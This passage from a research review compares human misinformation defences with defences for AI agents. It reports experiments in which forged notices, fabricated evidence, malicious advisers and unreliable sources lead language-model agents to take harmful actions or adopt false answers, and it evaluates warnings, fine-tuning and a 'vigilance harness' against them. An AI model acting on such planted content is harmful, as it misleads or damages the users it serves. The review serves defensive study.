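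Poor examples can't be the whole explanation, because the second prebunk used false notices written like the attacks and did no better. Another possibility is that a refutation protects mainly against what it refutes. McGuire found this when his students read the defence and the attack in one session. Kanaan and colleagues deliberately kept their examples separate from the test items, except in one condition of the rating experiment. In that condition, examples that closely resembled the test items made two of the three models better at telling the groups apart.

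The paper's one success with inoculation came in an earlier, smaller study. It used 20 false notices, each run five times, and the inoculation was a short handwritten example that named the tricks involved. Gemma-2-27B took the harmful action in 77% of trials with no message, 44% with a forewarning and 23% with the handwritten example, and still completed 90% of genuine requests. In Gemma-2-9B the example worked about as well as the forewarning (36% against 38%), and in Llama-3.1-8B it worked less well (32% against 20%). The Gemma-2-27B result shows that a good example can help, but the study offers no way to predict which models it will help.

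### Training instead of warning

Kanaan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the correct action. They trained comparison models for just as long on genuine notices only. They repeated each kind of training three times and tested the models on the 204 real attacks.

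| Model and procedure | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, genuine notices only | Harmful actions, both kinds | Genuine requests completed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

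With the rating question, training reduced harmful actions far more than any message did. Under the same conditions, the untrained models given the report-style prebunk had harmful action rates of 56.4% for Llama and 85.3% for Gemma. Llama refused almost no genuine requests, while Gemma refused about one in six.

The protection shrank without the rating question, although the training examples had never included it. Llama's results also varied so much between training runs that the confidence interval for the benefit includes zero. The test somewhat favored the trained models because it used the same four tools as their training. Adding the prebunk to the trained models reduced harm further, to 12.9% and 7.4%, but they then completed only about three-quarters of genuine requests.

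The second column of figures shows that training a model to use tools on honest requests alone made it more likely to carry out dishonest ones. Agent developers may therefore need to include examples of when not to act, just to undo this side effect of ordinary training.

Others have proposed similar training, which they call immunisation. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) suggest fine-tuning models on data that includes 5% to 10% falsehoods, labelled as false, so that the models learn to reject them. Like technique-based inoculation in people, the training is meant to target recurring patterns in false claims, as well as individual claims. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Sander van der Linden, the co-creator of *Bad News*, and Yara Kyrychenko also argued for immunising models.

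The proposal by Raza and colleagues addresses a different problem, models that repeat falsehoods such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A model could learn never to repeat that claim and still pay a fake invoice, because no list of known falsehoods would include the invoice. Kanaan and colleagues trained models to decide whether to act, so their results are a better guide for agents. The word "immunise" can obscure the fact that the protection they found varied with the model and the procedure, and that in one of two models it came with a tendency to refuse genuine requests.

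### Warning a model about intent

Two studies replace the general warning with an analysis of what a text's author might be trying to achieve. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) call their version intent-based inoculation. A model first reads a text along with descriptions of five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and decides which apply, giving reasons. It then receives the text again, with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and classifies the text as disinformation or credible.

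Five models used this intent analysis on five English datasets, and their average F1 score rose from 0.716 to 0.778. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of disinformation that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. It improved more for news articles (0.731 to 0.805) than for social media posts (0.686 to 0.720), and it also rose for texts published after the models' training data ended, which the models can't have memorised. In six other languages, scores rose by about 20% on average. Adding the intent analysis also improved results for prompts that already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the gain doesn't come only from having the model reason at greater length.

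However, F1 can rise without any improvement in discernment. Warning A in the earlier example made a reader more suspicious and left its d′ unchanged. Yet the reader's F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.73 on a test set that is half false, and from 0.61 to 0.64 if 36% of the items are false, about the average for these English datasets. Greater suspicion could therefore explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of it. The analogy with inoculation is also weak, because the model analyses the same text it has to judge, whereas an inoculated person prepares for text they haven't seen yet.

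Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, apply a similar idea to fabricated evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims and supporting evidence for each. Over several rounds, it then checked the evidence for conflicts with known facts and removed them. Seven models rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5, and the evidence raised their scores by 93% on average. As a defence, an "analyst" model described the deceptive intent behind each piece of evidence, and the researchers placed this description before the evidence.

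On the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average belief score was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with it. Using GPT-4.1 as the analyst lowered the score to 2.81, while using Qwen2.5-72B, which had no part in writing the evidence, lowered it to 3.51. Across four models, GPT-4.1 lowered belief scores by an average of 31.8% and Qwen2.5-72B by 11.0%. The 11.0% figure is closer to what defenders could expect, since they can rarely use the attacker's own model.

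All the claims in this test were false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have scored just as well. Wan and colleagues checked whether intent is recognisable, and GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim directly or indirectly. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so the check shows only that a model can tell whether a text supports a claim. An analyst instructed to describe deceptive intent might well find some in a sound clinical trial.

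### Warnings about documents and advisers

Simpler warnings have had very uneven effects. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with a document that argued for a wrong answer. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the document. The warning was one sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information.

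Without the warning, GPT-4o adopted the false answer about 44% of the time on one of the three question sets. The warning reduced that rate by 69%, to roughly 14%. GPT-4o mini's rate fell by 20%, from about 75% to 60%. (The paper's main text gives these reductions in percentage points, but its appendix defines them as relative changes, and GPT-4o's rate could not have fallen 69 points from 44%.) Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters hardly changed. Han and colleagues suspect that the larger commercial models follow system prompts more strictly. Since every document was misleading, they could not measure whether the warning also made models ignore good ones.

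*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how six more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, responded to both helpful and misleading advice. The models navigated websites to find a safe download, chose the best of several online listings, or picked the one code change that fixed a security flaw. An adviser, played by GPT-5, knew the right answer and was told either to help or to mislead. The researchers then added a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct.

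They compared this with what they call a vigilance harness, a program that consults the model three times in separate contexts. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second estimates that action's value, v, from −1 to 1, without seeing the adviser's arguments. A third picks an action with no knowledge of the advice. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5 and changes with each estimate. After the first one, with the settings in the paper, it becomes

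λ = 0.5 + v|v| / 4

When the adviser and the model disagree, the program follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds unaided. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, calculated from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
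| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% |

As in the notice experiment, the warning made the models rely less on both malicious and helpful advisers. It recovered 18 of the 41 points lost with the malicious adviser but removed 16 of the 20 points gained with the helpful one. If half of all advisers were malicious, the models would solve about 61% of tasks without the warning and 62% with it.

The harness did better against malicious advisers, but it came close to ignoring all advisers. Under the formula, with τ at 0.7, λ exceeds τ after one estimate only if v, the value the model gives the advice, is above 0.89. The models valued helpful advice at 0.54 on average, which brings λ to just 0.57, so in the two single-decision tasks the program will usually overrule a helpful adviser. The paper claims that the harness largely retains the benefit of good advice, but on average only about 3 of the 20 points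 remain.

The limits of a warning are clearest in the code tasks, where it recovered less than one percentage point, an effect indistinguishable from zero, while the harness recovered 22.5 points. The harness only let the models form a view before the adviser's arguments could influence them, without giving them any new skill or information. The models could often pick the right change by themselves, but once they had read the advice, a warning to distrust the adviser did not restore that ability. With only ten code tasks, ten shopping tasks and four navigation tasks, differences between the three kinds of task are uncertain, but this one is large.

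### What explains the conflicting results

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. The most favourable results come from studies in which models judge claims, while the two studies of actions found that warnings gave partial protection and had substantial drawbacks. Kanaan and colleagues found the same difference within individual models, whose ratings improved more reliably than their actions. But the contrast is partly due to study design. Neither Han and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues included accurate material alongside the false material, and if they had, they might have found equally large drawbacks.

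Model size alone does not explain whether a warning works. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to the warning in Han and colleagues' experiment, but in the notice experiment a forewarning cut its harmful actions by 21 points. The two tasks allowed different responses. Han and colleagues' multiple-choice format forced the model to pick an answer, so the warning could help only if the model detected the error and relied on its memory over the document. In the notice experiment, the model could decline to act, which requires no knowledge of what is true. That would also explain why it carried out fewer genuine requests.

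A warning also depends on the model having another way to reach the right answer. GPT-4o already knew the answers, and Robinson and colleagues' models could solve most tasks unaided. A model that reads about a changed office address, or about a law that exists only in an experiment, has neither advantage. It can refuse or look further, but general instructions to verify claims helped only partly in *DRNOISE*.

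Models still differ in how they respond. Qwen3-14B and Gemini 3.6 Flash received the same 44-word message about the same notices. One behaved almost exactly as before, while the other stopped most of its harmful actions and nearly half of its useful ones.

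## Media-literacy training and prompts to judge the source

Media-literacy training teaches general rules, such as finding out who publishes a page, while inoculation refutes a sample of the misleading material. The rules can apply to any topic, but they help only readers who use them at the right moment and know enough to use them well.

### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

In April 2017, Facebook showed users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news. One read, "If shocking claims in the headline sound unbelievable, they probably are." *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) tested ten of these tips on 4,907 Americans and six adapted ones on two groups in India. One Indian group was 3,273 Hindi speakers who took part online, most of them graduates. Interviewers visited the other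 group, 3,744 people in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh. A random subset of each group received the tips. Everyone then rated the accuracy of real headlines on a four-point scale. Some headlines came from mainstream outlets, and others were ones fact-checkers had found false.

The table gives the share of headlines that the two online groups rated as accurate. The d′ values are rough because they come from these rounded shares.

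| Group | False, no tips | False, tips | Mainstream, no tips | Mainstream, tips | d′, no tips | d′, tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 24% | 57% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| India, online | 49% | 44% | 63% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

(The paper's text describes the American mainstream figures as the share of people who doubted the headlines. That would contradict its finding that the tips slightly reduced belief in mainstream news, so the table treats them as the share who believed.)

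Guess and colleagues measured discernment as the difference between a person's average ratings of mainstream and false headlines. The tips widened it by 26.5% in the United States and by about 17% in the online Indian group. The effects on belief in false headlines were small (Cohen's d of 0.20 and 0.11, respectively). Both groups also became slightly more suspicious of mainstream news, so the tips shifted response bias as well as discernment. About three weeks later, roughly a third of the American gain in discernment remained, and the researchers could no longer detect one in India.

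In the rural group, the tips had no detectable effect on belief in either kind of headline. Only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online group, so most had little practice with online news. Even in the online group, only 28% could correctly answer questions about the tips they had just read, compared with 66% of the Americans. But the difference in discernment gains between the two Indian groups could be due to chance, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the tips work for one group and not the other.

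The tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.20 points on the four-point scale. A bare forewarning lowered them by 0.08 points in an earlier American study, although the two studies used different people and headlines. The practical benefit is smaller than these ratings suggest, because Americans mostly read mainstream news. Using web-tracking data, Guess and colleagues estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. They found no measurable change in visits to false news sites.

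Other research on such training also finds benefits, with some of the same side effects. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, found that the training generally helps. But in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, brief tips on cancer news made people more sceptical of accurate stories as well as inaccurate ones.

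### Looking beyond the page

Facebook's tips direct readers' attention to the headline. Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar page and look up what others say about its publisher, a habit researchers call lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a randomised study across an urban school district, students who practised lateral reading became better at judging the credibility of online material.

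*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 experiments that taught people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 on a scale comparable to Cohen's d, and lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. Results varied widely, and the effect in a new study should fall between −0.33 and 1.17 (the 95% prediction interval). If the effects follow a normal curve, the training would do harm in about one study in seven. It worked better in schools and universities than elsewhere, so the average may be too optimistic for adults who see a brief message online.

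A trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), found smaller gains. Researchers taught one group to look up the news outlet and another to search for the claim itself. Both groups improved slightly in discernment, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Two weeks later the control group had improved too, and there was no longer a detectable difference between the groups. Looking up the outlet mainly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim mainly increased trust in trustworthy ones.

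Looking up false claims online can also make people believe them more, according to published evidence that Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) cite in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

People may already have much of the skill that these lessons teach. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found a large gap (d = 1.12) between people's ratings of true and false news. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, paying participants also improved their judgement of scientific information, even when the material was technical. Payment cannot teach anyone science, so these participants must have had ability or effort they weren't using.

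Accuracy prompts try to get people to use the judgment they already have, without teaching them anything. A typical prompt asks someone to judge whether a single headline is accurate before they decide which other headlines to share. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 of their group's experiments on these prompts, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group.

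*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the effect in the same 20 experiments as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the difference between how readily people share true and false headlines. The two figures are compatible because that difference is small to begin with. If people would share 40% of true headlines and 35% of false ones, reducing the sharing of false headlines by a tenth, to 31.5%, would widen the difference from 5 points to 8.5, an increase of 70%.

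Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, independently repeated one of the original experiments, on headlines about COVID-19, and found no effect among the first 701 participants. After they added 882 more, they found a small effect, with a d for sharing discernment of 0.14 in the prompted group and 0.10 in the control group. A reminder may therefore help, but a gain this small leaves most of the difference between ability and behaviour unexplained.

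### Measuring whether a model weighs the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models change their minds more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Each trial has three steps:

1. The model answers a question that has a numerical answer. This is its prior, P₁.
2. The experimenters tell it that a named news site gives a certain answer. This claim, C, is a third, a half, one, two or three times the true answer, T.
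3. The model answers again. This is its posterior, P₂.

Suppose the question is how many countries there are in Africa. The true answer is 54, and the model's first answer is 50. The experimenters then tell it that a news site gives the number as 108, and the model changes its answer to 60. Its update, |P₁ − P₂|, is 10.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the reliability of the site, which Ashkinaze and colleagues took from a composite of published ratings. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that ignores reliability scores 0. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement that the claim offers:

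I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

In the example, I is 4 − 54 = −50, so a good model would hardly move. The researchers also counted how often a model kept a correct answer when given a false claim.

All 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on source discernment. Judging by their narrow margins of error, these figures seem to combine results from a plain question and four more elaborate prompts. Ashkinaze and colleagues also report results from the plain question alone for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.03 and 0.02. Chance could explain both scores. Telling these two models that they had found the claim through a web search made no detectable difference.

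A correlation across all the questions might hide a real sensitivity to sources, because the questions use different units. The researchers also compared pairs of trials that had the same question and the same claim, with a more reliable site in one than in the other, which avoids this problem. The models made the larger update for the more reliable site in 51% to 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. If as many as half the pairs were ties, the models would still have made the larger update for the more reliable site in only 52% to 54% of the rest.

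The models' rankings depended very little on the source. They had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, and even the larger correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in the ranks.

That neglect did not make them less accurate in this experiment, because Ashkinaze and colleagues paired sites and claims at random. A reliable site was no more likely to be right than an unreliable one. On the real web, reliable sites usually are more likely to be right, so an agent with the same habit would make avoidable errors.

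GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at judging claims (truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22) but worse at judging sources (source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03). GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also made better use of claims on subjects they already knew well, which is a drawback for agents because they most need to search when a subject is unfamiliar.

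### What four prompts changed

Each of the four longer prompts changed how the model gave its second answer.

| Prompt | Instruction | Result compared with the plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Think the answer through before giving it | Two measures related to truth improved |
| Rate the source first | Score the source's reliability from 0 to 1, then update in proportion | Source discernment rose to 0.089 |
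| Update like a Bayesian | Treat the first answer as a prior belief and the source's reliability as the strength of the new evidence | Source discernment rose, but truth discernment fell |
| Defend a correct answer | Decide whether the first answer was correct, and keep it if so | The model kept more correct answers |

The Bayesian prompt, which asked models to weigh evidence by its source, did harm because models changed their answers too much and often gave up correct ones. They seem to have taken the instruction as a reason to revise. The defence prompt has the opposite risk, that a model might keep a wrong answer it believes is right. A measure that covers only correct answers would miss this.

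Rating the source helped the most directly, but 0.089 is still close to zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the models' ratings to distinguish between misjudging a source and failing to use that judgement. The models' average ratings of the sites correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings, so they were moderately accurate. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models only partly used them.

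The second figure may overstate how much the models used the source. If updates depended on a site's reliability only through a fixed rating of that site, the two correlations would multiply to about 0.19, twice the observed 0.089. The difference is likely because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the site. They could then give the same site a low rating whenever its claim looked implausible, and part of the 0.46 would reflect doubts about the claim rather than use of the source.

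### Dubious sources in summaries

Ashkinaze and colleagues' plain question included no instruction to consider reliability. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) included one in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to an online fan fiction site. Each document had a web address or other source label, and the prompt included an instruction for the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources.

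The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document contradict each other. In the third, the model summarises a topic from one reliable and one unreliable document that contain different facts. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. The last two columns are averages over three reliable sources.

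| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 11% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 4% | 38% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 5% | 52% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the differences between tasks are still informative. o3 almost always chose the right document when two disagreed, but when fan fiction was the only source for a fact, it repeated the fact nearly every time. It also included fan fiction in half of its summaries. It evidently could tell the sources apart, but it used that ability mainly when a contradiction forced it to choose. A false page that adds a detail no other source mentions would not create such a contradiction.

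All the models could rank the sources correctly when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them directly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration. It found no corroboration, yet its summary named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Models that reason before answering did better overall, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

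The contradiction task is the only one of the three that penalises general distrust, because it counts "I don't know" as an error. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score when fan fiction was the only source. The difference in style between a story and an encyclopaedia entry may also have made the task easier. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, into which they inserted conflicting details. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 24%, compared with 9%. Forgeries that copy a newspaper's style would therefore probably fool models more often than the fan fiction results suggest.

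Experiments still find that models defer to sources on weak grounds. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct trivia answers when a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Explicit reliability scores do not always correct this. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), some models barely responded to the scores. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models followed hints from a predictor even though the prompt described it as no better than chance.

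### Making the outside check routine

People and models both seem to have more knowledge about sources than they use, and questions that prompt them to use it help both somewhat. For example, Kanaan and colleagues' models took fewer harmful actions when they had to rate a notice first. But these questions can't supply missing knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues used established news sites, which a model may have learned about in training. AI Policy Watch, the site that misled agents about the Agent Accountability Act, exists only in an experiment, so a model asked to rate it would have to guess from its name and style.

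Lateral reading could fill that gap. People often skip it because it takes time, but an agent can search for a publisher in seconds. Neither Ashkinaze and colleagues nor Ahdritz and Kleiman gave their models a search tool, so their results show how models use information they recall, not how well they would investigate a source. Shah and Ozgur's agents did have a search tool but hardly searched more when articles conflicted. Developers might therefore do better to have the agent's software search for the publisher before the model reads the page.

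Such a check would still depend on what the search finds. The forgeries that worked best on Chen and colleagues' agents used a review and a forum post to back up a fake institution. An agent that looked up the institution could find these planted pages and mistake them for independent confirmation. A safer check would count only sources that the page's author is unlikely to control, such as an official register or an established newspaper. For the penalty question, the agent would look for the text of the law.

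## Labels that state how reliable a source is

With a reliability label, the reader doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar site such as AI Policy Watch, and only has to give someone else's judgement the right weight. This is hard for many language models, including some that can identify without error which of two sources has the better record.

### Labels on posts and on websites

Social media platforms attach warning labels to posts that fact-checkers have found false or misleading. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand reviewed the research and concluded that these labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread. They then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024). Participants judged true and false news posts, and some saw labels on most of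 the false ones. According to MIT Sloan, the labels reduced belief and willingness to share even in the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, and Rand saw no sign of backfire. The issuer of the label may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) calls the evidence mixed but cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI.

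The labels in the pooled experiments appeared on false posts, so a participant who believed every label would have judged all the labelled posts correctly. The results therefore show that people heed labels, but not whether they would give the right weight to a label that is sometimes wrong.

A rating of a whole website calls for more judgement, because unreliable sites publish some true stories and reliable sites publish some false ones. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested such ratings in ordinary browsing. The researchers used the browser extension NewsGuard, for which journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. A green shield appears beside links to sites that score 60 or more, and a red one beside links to the rest. In mid-2020 the researchers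 encouraged a randomly chosen part of a sample of American adults to install the extension. They surveyed 3,337 people again about three weeks later and had web-tracking data for 968.

On average, the labels had no measurable effect on the quality of the news people read, their trust in the media, or their belief in true and false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study could have detected effects of about 0.07 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.09 on reading habits, so any average benefit was probably very small.

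Most participants had little to gain from the labels, because more than 65% hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. They may also have seen few labels, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The tenth of participants with the poorest news diets seemed to benefit. The average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were active. It rose by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging and the coloured ratings disappeared, which fits with people having learned which sites to avoid. However, Aslett and colleagues ran this unplanned analysis after finding no average effect, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

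Neither explanation for the null result applies to an agent, because software can put a label beside every search result, and an agent may meet many unreliable pages if people write them to deceive it. Coverage is a bigger problem. NewsGuard had rated a little over 5,000 news sites, and a week-old page promoting a brand would have no rating. Readers may even take a missing warning as a sign that a page is reliable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect.

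### The weight a reliability figure deserves

Suppose a question has four possible answers and a source picks answer A. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong answers at random. It therefore picks A with probability r if A is correct and (1 − r)/3 if A is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of these two probabilities, 3r/(1 − r).

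Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so 50% has log-odds of zero, and

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25% the source is only guessing, and the added term is zero. Below 25% the term is negative, because the source's choice of A is then evidence against A. The term is −1.85 at r = 5% and 4.04 at r = 95%, a difference of 5.89. A reader who starts at 50% on A should go down to 14% if the 5% source chooses A, and up to 98% if the 95% source does.

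The weight a source should get depends on the number of possible answers as well as how often the source is right. If there are k possible answers and the source is right with probability r, the weight is the natural log of (k − 1)r/(1 − r). A source that is right 40% of the time therefore supports its answer when there are four possible answers, with a weight of 0.69, but counts against it when there are two, with a weight of −0.41. A reader given only a label such as "low reliability" has to guess both r and k.

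The formula also works only if errors are random. If the publisher of AI Policy Watch would print $8.7 million whatever the law said, the figure is equally likely to appear whether it is true or false, so it deserves no weight. A score based on the site's other pages would not reflect this if those pages were accurate.

### Stated accuracy in two small models

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compares two small models against this standard. The researchers limited the study to models of 2 to 4 billion parameters because they needed hundreds of answers to every question. The prompt described an independent predictor that had a given accuracy and picked at random among the wrong options when it erred, then named the option it had picked. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with and without this hint, and the researchers used the share of runs that ended in the named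 option as the model's probability for that option. The named option stayed the same throughout, so only the description of the predictor varied.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
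| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

As the predictor's stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, Qwen's shift grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40, compared with an ideal increase of 5.89. Qwen gave the 95% predictor almost exactly the right weight but misjudged the poor predictors, which are the ones a warning label is for. It chose the named option in 49% of runs without a hint, and in 84% when the prompt gave the predictor an accuracy of 5%. Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy, choosing the named option in 71% of runs at 5% and 75% at 95%.

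The results look flat partly because of the method. Counting over 200 runs cannot measure a very large shift, so the highest and lowest values in the table are probably too close to the middle, though this cannot turn a negative shift into a positive one.

When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* the named option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models followed this plain rejection, but they didn't treat an answer from a predictor with 5% accuracy as evidence against that answer. A label that states the conclusion, such as "this site's figure is probably wrong", might work better than a score, though the experiment didn't test such a label.

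Describing the source as hostile reduced its influence more than giving it a low score did. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, but only by about 0.44 in both models, compared with more than 2 for a suggestion from the user's dog. An increase of 0.44 would raise a probability from 50% to about 61%. In some runs, the models' written reasoning gave the source's stated intent as grounds for rejecting the answer. In others, the models treated the suggestion as an instruction to follow. Prompt injection depends on the same confusion between evidence and instructions.

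In the test closest to an agent's situation, the suggestion appeared in a passage that the prompt described as retrieved from an external question-and-answer page. In one condition, a sentence before the passage said that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds.

| Model and source quoted in the passage | No warning | Warning |
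|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning removed between 1 and 2 units, roughly half the effect. A remaining shift of 0.99 still raises a probability from 50% to 73%, and one of 2.06 raises it to 89%. Because all the suggested answers given to Gemma and 188 of the 200 given to Qwen were wrong, the test can't show how often the warning would make a model ignore a correct passage.

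### Track records in larger models

Not all larger models have this problem. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed about a fact, such as where an object was. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records, left everything else the same, and measured how often the model's choice changed with the records. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had the better record.

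The study had no defined correct answer, since either source could be right. But when nothing else separates the reports, Bayes' rule favours the source with the better record, so an ideal reader forced to choose would switch every time, a change of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 points |
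| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All seven models could read the records, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on them. The others relied partly on different cues. GPT-5.4 ignored the records, but its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations, which is a sound reason to change a choice. Qwen3.5-27B also ignored the records, and its choices shifted by 44 points depending on the order in which the reports appeared, which is irrelevant.

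Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts, including each source's record, raised the effect of the swap to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 14 in Qwen3.6-27B, while adding irrelevant text of similar length left it close to zero. Presenting the same facts as a structured list made little further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In Qwen3.5-9B, none of these changes raised the effect above 0.6 points, although that model could usually identify the better source.

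So a label may need an instruction on how to use it, placed close to the decision, but such instructions carry risks. The Bayesian prompt that Ashkinaze and colleagues tried made models give up too many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' models had no earlier answer to give up, so their study could not test this risk. When a separate, trusted record settled the question, the three Qwen models were right every time, with or without the rule.

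Models made much better use of a source's record in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) than in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. Guan had six models read a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. The models then rated a new forecast from 0 to 100. A reader who starts undecided and takes the log at face value should give the first villager's forecast 90 and the second's 50, a gap of 40 points. The models' gaps ranged from 15.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B to 41.1 in Qwen3.5-27B. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, swapping the records had changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by less than one point.

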